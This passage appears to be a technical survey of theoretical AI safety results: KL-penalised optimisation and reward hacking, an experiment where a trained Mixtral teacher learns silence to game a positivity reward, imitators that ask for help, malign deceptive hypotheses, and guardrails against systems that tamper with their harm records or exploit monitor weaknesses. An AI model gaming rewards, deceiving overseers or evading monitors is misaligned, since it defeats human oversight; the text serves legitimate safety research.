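
More demonstrations hardly help. As they accumulate, the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

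A Rényi penalty would help only if the budget is small. If Δ is 100, a policy that switches to the plan 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and a Rényi divergence of about 60 nats at order 2. A policy that always switches has a divergence of at most 69.3 nats by either measure.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy fits within the budget. The danger comes from a further assumption that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward. The number in the third step may also take many bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues point out that aiming for a slightly lower reward could make the number simpler, though the plan might be somewhat worse. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree.

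They looked for a milder version of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model played both teacher and student in a conversation, and they trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, using the positivity of each student reply, as scored by another model, as the reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the teacher's policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

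With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply was scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides were silent, the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

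When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student with repeated silence. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's within a small budget. It doesn't test whether the best plans for gaining reward are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

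### How far the search goes

These results show that bad policies with high scores exist near the base policy, but training may not reach them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy according to the rewards of its own answers. Each answer affects the update in proportion to its current probability, so if the reward model is wrong only about answers the starting policy almost never gives, training follows nearly the same path as it would with the true reward.

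This protection weakens quickly as training continues. In their simplified model, the starting probability has to be about 22,000 times smaller for each additional unit of training time. The result also doesn't cover direct searches for high-scoring answers, such as Kwa and colleagues' attack on reward models.

Some errors in a reward model even speed up learning. If the policy produces a mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on a correct reward first makes the mediocre answer more likely, and progress can then stall for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as bad avoids this delay.

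A reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the results of training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Even when they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that were probably harmless, its rank correlation with the improvement in quality stayed below 0.4. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that at almost any two levels of accuracy, one reward model can train a policy much more slowly than another because its scores vary less across the policy's initial answers.

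A stronger optimiser would lose the protection that comes from rarely trying bad answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest fitted reward. They ask how many bits about people's preferences the reward must contain for the average result to reach a safety threshold V. Let b be slightly more than the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, and let a be the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The reward must contain at least

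(1/a) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))] bits.

The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and so has to identify safe ones for many different circumstances. With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the minimum is 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) if a is 10^−6, and about 290 terabytes if a is 10^−15. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive in realistic settings, but nobody has measured these quantities. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but this reduces the requirement only if an agent can reach some outcome in a group more reliably than it can reach any single one.

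There is also a proof that weak optimisation can help. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some combination of reward function and KL penalty strength produces a better policy than the best one chosen without information, as long as the policies that could be chosen without information differ in quality. The proof doesn't show how to find that strength.

### Collecting feedback on the policy's own answers

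Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences continuously as a way out. In the opening example, a user who tried the overrated action would soon see it fail. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, proves that a simple loop of this kind can make only a limited total of mistakes. In each round:

1. The current policy gives several answers to a new prompt.
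2. A person picks the best one.
3. Developers refit the reward model by log loss on all the choices so far.
4. The next policy maximises the fitted reward with a KL penalty.

The loop is greedy because it has no step that favours uncertain answers. Kang measures regret by the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest, and proves that total regret stays below a constant however many rounds there are. The best previous bound Kang reports for the loop grows as log T, where T is the number of rounds, but it bounds KL-regularised regret, which scores the whole randomised policy and includes the KL penalty.

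The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a suitably limited class and that the best answer always beats the second-best by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, any reward function that ranks a wrong answer first on a non-negligible share of prompts has excess log loss above some minimum. The KL penalty keeps every answer's probability within a fixed factor of its base probability, so the loop keeps collecting evidence about all of them. The chance of choosing such a reward function therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the expected number of mistakes over all rounds is finite.

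Kang attributes the logarithm in the other measure to the randomness of the policy. More precisely, the comparison policy is also random, and the regret in each round is proportional to the KL divergence between the two. Even after the top answer is right, reward errors of order 1/√t keep shifting the probabilities slightly, which adds regret of order 1/t in round t and order log T in total. Once the errors are smaller than the margin, they no longer change which answer comes first, just as small forecast errors don't harm a user whose decision threshold is far from the true probability.

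Kang repeated an earlier simulation with six possible answers, running it 50 times for each of three penalty strengths. Total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. The theoretical constant can be far larger than the regret seen in these runs. With two answers per round, it contains the factor e^(8R), where R is the largest absolute reward divided by the weight of the KL penalty. This factor is about 3,000 when R = 1 and 2 × 10^17 when R = 5. The regret measure also leaves out the other answers that the policy shows people while collecting comparisons. If one of those answers could do irreversible harm, constant regret for the top-ranked answer would not prevent it.

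## Acting only where plausible models agree

A Bayesian mixture can lead its user to take a disastrous action when false hypotheses together outweigh the true one. A more cautious user acts only when every plausible hypothesis predicts that the action is safe, and otherwise asks someone who knows. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this user never takes an action that the true hypothesis predicts to be harmful. This guarantee holds however large the possible losses are, whereas Hutter's bound requires an upper limit on them. But the number of questions may far exceed the number of errors the mixture would make.

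### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to an imitator. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and keeps learning for as long as it acts. Nothing resets after a mistake. In each step, the imitator does the following:

1. Rank the models by their current weights, counting only the demonstrator's own actions as evidence.
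2. Keep every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. These are the plausible models, and α is a small number that the designer chooses.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Take the action with that probability.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

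For example, suppose an imitator with α = 0.001 is driving a car up to a junction.

| Model | Weight | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 39% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.99% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitator acting alone | | 50% | 20% | 0% |

Model D has too little weight to count as plausible. The imitator turns left 50% of the time, goes straight 20% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the other 30%. It turns right only if the demonstrator tells it to. A mixture of the four models would turn right by itself about 0.3% of the time, even if the road on the right led off a bridge.

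### Why unlikely events stay unlikely

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. When the demonstrator's actions come from the true model, the inverse of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average. This inverse starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. As long as it stays below 1/α, the model passes the test in step 2.

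While the true model is plausible, the minimum in step 3 can't exceed the demonstrator's probability for an action. An event that the demonstrator would never cause therefore has a total probability of at most α/w over any number of steps. If w is 2^−100 and α is 2^−110, this bound is about 0.1%. An ordinary imitator with an excess log loss of 69 nats could cause the same event in almost every course. The result requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

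Events that the demonstrator causes only occasionally can become more common under the imitator. Suppose the demonstrator turns left and right equally often, but another plausible model always turns left. The imitator turns left by itself half the time and asks the demonstrator the other half, and the demonstrator chooses left half of those times. The car therefore turns left 75% of the time instead of 50%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over successive actions, so the drift depends on how often the imitator asks.

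Cohen and colleagues limit this with a theorem about θ:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³,

and A is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so questions must become rarer over time, but they need not stop. If the imitator asked with probability 1/√t in step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet it would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never finish.

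The theorem also limits how much the probabilities of events can differ between the imitator and the demonstrator after t steps. As long as the true model stays plausible, KL(imitator‖demonstrator) is at most of order t^(2/3) × s^(1/3), so the average per step goes to zero. An imitator's log loss controls only the opposite divergence, KL(demonstrator‖imitator).

Now let p be the probability that some event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator were acting. For very small p, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays plausible is at most about

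t²s/(ln(1/p))³.

This limit goes to zero as p does, but slowly. Squaring p, which takes one in a million to one in a trillion, divides the limit by only eight.

Cohen and colleagues see this as a way to avoid assuming bounded losses. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a bad event, but they try to keep the chance of a devastating one far below 1%. If a competent demonstrator gives an event zero probability, the reason for avoiding it may be arbitrarily strong. The demonstrator's caution therefore provides information about losses that nobody has written down, although this information is only as good as the demonstrator's judgement.

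### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each answer is yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client's tastes. Three clients with four probabilities each give 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own.

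With α = 10^−14, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Most steps require no recommendation, so the share of recommendations the demonstrator handled, about 4%, is more informative than the number of questions per step. At step 1,000 of one run, plausible models assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one combination of answers for one client. The imitator gave that combination without asking 11% of the time, which matches the lowest of those probabilities.

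If all the models start with equal weight, α/w is about five in a billion, so the guarantee about events the demonstrator would never cause is strong, but the other limits are weak. The constant s is about 2 × 10^50, while the cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768. Over the whole run, the formula for unlikely events falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−6 × 10^19). The imitator did far better than the theorems guarantee, but the problem was small and the true model was on the list.

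### When avoiding every error takes 1/w questions

A mixture's errors about a deterministic truth grow only with log(1/w), but in the online discussion of the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave an example in which avoiding every error takes about 1/w questions.

Suppose there are N = 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,024 decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, every false hypothesis predicts that the same catastrophic action is best, and only the true one predicts that the safe action is best. On each of the other decisions, a different false hypothesis wrongly predicts that the safe action would be catastrophic, and all the rest predict that the safe action is best. On every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the learner can't tell whether that hypothesis is the true one,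 so it may have to ask 1,023 times.

A mixture that followed the majority would make at most one error, which would be the catastrophe but would also eliminate every false hypothesis at once. A question whose answer confirms the majority eliminates only one false hypothesis. With a prior weight of 2^−100, a mixture would make at most 100 errors in the same structure, while acting only where the models agree could require about 10^30 questions.

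Cohen agreed that the number of questions can't be lower than this in the worst case, and that the paper's bound is higher. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the constant s grows like 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof would reduce it.

Cohen doubted that real hypotheses would behave like this from the start. If a learner first sees a paragraph of ordinary text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth will probably have predicted something else. Every observation that eliminates half of the total weight doubles the truth's share, so 100 of them would raise it from 2^−100 to near 1. For this reason, the paper suggests letting the demonstrator act for a while at the beginning. The remaining hypotheses may include some that predict perfectly until they choose to err, each at a different moment. Christiano replied that these are the hypotheses a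 safety theorem has to deal with, so the fast early progress doesn't solve the problem.

### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed an algorithm whose cost depends on how much weight the dangerous hypotheses have compared with the truth. The simplest version has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. It assumes that:

- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with less.
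- The malign hypotheses, those that would mislead the user on purpose, have a total prior weight of at most ε.
- A predictor that used only non-malign hypotheses would be safe.
- Asking a question never makes a safe course of action unsafe.

In each round, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The algorithm answers 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It answers 1 in the opposite cases, and otherwise asks. When the lead exceeds ε, removing every malign hypothesis would not change the majority, so the algorithm gives the same answer as a predictor without them.

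At first, the algorithm asks only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each question removes about half of what remains. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, the remaining weight is of order ε. From then on, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total number of questions is therefore

O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ).

| ε | δ | Questions from halving, about | Questions from single removals, about |
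|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 2^−20 | 20 | 1 |
| 2^−20 | 2^−30 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2^−20 | 2^−120 | 20 | 10^30 |

A small δ does no harm as long as ε is small too. In Christiano's example, nearly all the weight is on malign hypotheses, so ε/δ is about N and the algorithm still has to query almost every time.

The savings depend on the assumption that honest hypotheses are safe. The algorithm follows an honest majority even when that majority is wrong, so it does not protect against a rare disaster that most honest hypotheses underestimate. Kosoy also pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis.

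### How large is ε/δ?

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number to be something like ε²/δ². But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. He would not be surprised if, among models that take a trillion bits to describe, an honest one needed 100 bits more than a malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion.

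Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. A malign model has to compute the truth and also determine when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer to write out than the program itself. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, and the long one might be the simulation of a person that an honest model needs. This is a good reason not to accept Cohen's argument as a general rule, but it doesn't show which model is shorter in practice.

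Kosoy was also more optimistic than Christiano. One of Kosoy's arguments was that ε/δ could be large only if our universe were much easier to describe as a simulation run by manipulators. We would then almost certainly be living in such a simulation, which would be a worse problem than AI. Kosoy withdrew this argument after accepting a premise of the malign-prior argument, that a hypothesis about manipulators can save many bits in explaining why the predictor receives the data it does. Kosoy then proposed a prior with a separate allowance for that part of the explanation, so that the honest hypothesis is no longer at a disadvantage. Christiano feared that manipulators would exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, but Kosoy expected most flaws to affect ε and δ about equally.

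They also discussed whether malign hypotheses would err at different moments. If many err at once, a single question eliminates them all. Cohen argued that spreading out the errors would help malign hypotheses as a group, because people would tire of answering, but that no individual hypothesis has a reason to choose a worse moment. Christiano replied that if people will answer only a billion questions and there are two billion capable malign hypotheses, at least one of their best opportunities must have a good chance of going unchecked. Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't have to guess when to ask, because disagreement triggers the question. That holds as long as people keep answering and α is low enough to keep an honest model plausible.

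Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure ε/δ. Christiano had two further worries that would apply even if the ratio turned out to be manageable. The first was that practical learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so checking many could multiply the computation needed by ε/δ. The second was that if every cautious system stopped to ask at the same moment, waiting might itself be dangerous.

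### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Plaut and colleagues avoid priors over hypotheses. Their learner asks a mentor when a case is unlike any it has asked about before. It tries to maximise the product, across rounds, of its chances of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the learner's, and it should go to zero.

A learner who rarely asks for help can't always avoid catastrophe as reliably as its mentor. The proof divides the inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing it for one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million sections and the learner asks 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds. At least 99% of the sections never contain a question, so the learner guesses wrong in about half of all rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk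 of catastrophe of only one in four million, but 50 million of them leave the learner with about a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would have avoided with certainty.

The positive result relies on these assumptions:

- **Similar cases have similar answers.** If x and x′ are two inputs, using the mentor's action for x′ in case x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, for some fixed L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
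- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. For some classes, the inputs must also be random enough that an adversary can't pick them exactly.
- **The mentor is never hopeless.** The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe stays above some positive minimum in every round.

The learner never observes how close it came to catastrophe and learns only from the mentor's actions. It runs a version of Hedge that occasionally asks the mentor at random. It takes the action Hedge selects only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar case, and otherwise asks the mentor. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. Over a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes with a risk of at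 most 0.0001 each, for a total risk of at most about 0.01.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions n grows. Regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T rounds, and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table again ignores constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of a million rounds with a question | Regret over a million rounds | Growth in rounds needed to halve the share |
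|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 64 times |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 4.4 trillion times |

A learner that describes each case by ten numbers would still ask for help in most of the first million rounds. Plaut and colleagues note that the learner doesn't need to know L or how to encode the cases, but it does need a reliable way to judge how similar two cases are. They don't know whether standard methods for detecting unusual inputs are good enough for this.

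A learner can easily avoid catastrophe if it does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to reward, in environments where actions can permanently close off later options. It proves that a learner's average regret and rate of asking questions can both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. Regret now compares the learner with the mentor acting from the same starting point, so it counts the reward a learner loses by ruining its prospects, even if the learner does the best it can afterwards. The same similarity assumption is necessary, and the learner only has to match the mentor. According to the paper, Kosoy proved in 2019 that a learner can do better than its mentor if there are finitely many situations and hypotheses, and the mentor takes only safe actions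 and has some chance of taking the best one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a planner that uses a Bayesian mixture but is cautious because its hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or lower. Suppose every plan has a probability p of leading to −L forever and otherwise earns 1 in every step. Each plan's expected value is then 1 − (L + 1)p, which reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough to make the planner hand over control. A large L therefore has much the same effect as a small α.

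The planner also hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn strategies it wouldn't try by itself. In the long run, it does nearly as well as its best mentor in almost every step. It never causes an event with a short enough description unless a mentor has caused it first. The bound on how far it falls short of its mentors grows with ln(1/w) rather than 1/w, but one term also grows like L³. A hypothesis that predicts disaster after a new event needs extra bits to describe that event, so guarding against events that take 20 bits to describe would need an L of roughly two million. The guarantee is therefore most useful for events that are simple to describe and that the mentors are sure to avoid.

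### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

A guardrail for another system needs a probability of harm for each action that system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds that probability by replacing the average hypothesis with a cautious one. For example, suppose three hypotheses have these weights and forecasts for one action:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Forecast probability of harm |
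|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% |
| Average | | 0.78% |

A guardrail that blocks actions with a harm probability above 1% would allow this one if it used the average, but would block it if it used the 60% from the most cautious plausible hypothesis.

Their main bound uses the same plausible set as the imitator. If α is less than δw, where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

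true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis,

at every time and for every action. The data can come from a changing process, including one that depends on the system's own actions. The truth must be among the hypotheses, and choosing α requires a lower limit on its weight.

Another version of the bound multiplies each hypothesis's probability of harm by its current weight. The true probability of harm is at most the largest of these products divided by δw. In the example, the largest product is 0.006. If w is 1% and δ is 5%, the bound is 12, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

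When the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. After enough data, the true hypothesis has more weight than any other. The chosen hypothesis then has no more weight than the true one, but its product is at least as large, so its harm probability is at least as high. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee has begun to apply.

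Bengio and colleagues also consider a system that tampers with the record of its harm. One hypothesis predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether someone records it. Their predictions are identical until the record is first wrong, so earlier data cannot favour the right one. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain plausible until then. If the right hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses could miss it if the other hypothesis had much more weight.

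### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated agent with ten actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, all given equal prior weight. The agent seeks high rewards, but an episode ends in an explosion if any reward exceeds a set limit. Otherwise, it lasts at most 25 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the cautious guardrails with one that used the average forecast and another that knew the true probabilities.

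With α close to zero, the main guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The guardrail for independent data was about as restrictive as the main one with a small α, although the assumptions behind the independent-data version did not hold here.

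To guarantee the bound with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The test suggests that a guardrail with this guarantee would allow very few actions, since it blocked nearly everything when α was small. With a large α, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for safer actions, and it usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

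Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. If the guardrail allows actions with a true harm probability of 10%, an agent that takes 25 of them has a 93% chance of dying. Even with the guardrail that used the true harm probabilities, the agent often died at this threshold.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. One false hypothesis that predicts harm from every action can block them all for as long as it remains plausible, and refusing to act provides no evidence against it. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which could eliminate such hypotheses, but the agent would again have to ask for help. They also don't know how to search efficiently for the most cautious hypothesis, or how to correct for errors when a neural network approximates the probabilities. The agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network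 underestimates.

### LawZero's later guardrail

LawZero, the organisation behind the 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, expects to use such a predictor to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that paper two years after the harm bound, and its guardrail uses the average over hypotheses instead of the most cautious hypothesis.

Suppose the guardrail withholds an answer only if it would more than double the odds of harm. Averaged over the three hypotheses in the table, the probability of harm is 0.78% with the answer and 0.5% without it. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.6, so the guardrail releases the answer. If hypothesis C is true, the actual chance of harm is 60%. The 2026 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it defines safety by the average forecast. The average is easier to approximate than the 2024 bound and less likely to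 block everything, but using it loses the bound's protection when the true hypothesis predicts harm and has little weight.

The 2026 theorem instead limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one with the coordinated errors described earlier. It states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because sustained harm needs many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They have measured neither number, and their proof is simple algebra once they assume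 C is limited.

They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe option. Where it carries its own risk, as it might for a doctor in an emergency, they say the threshold needs a separate analysis.
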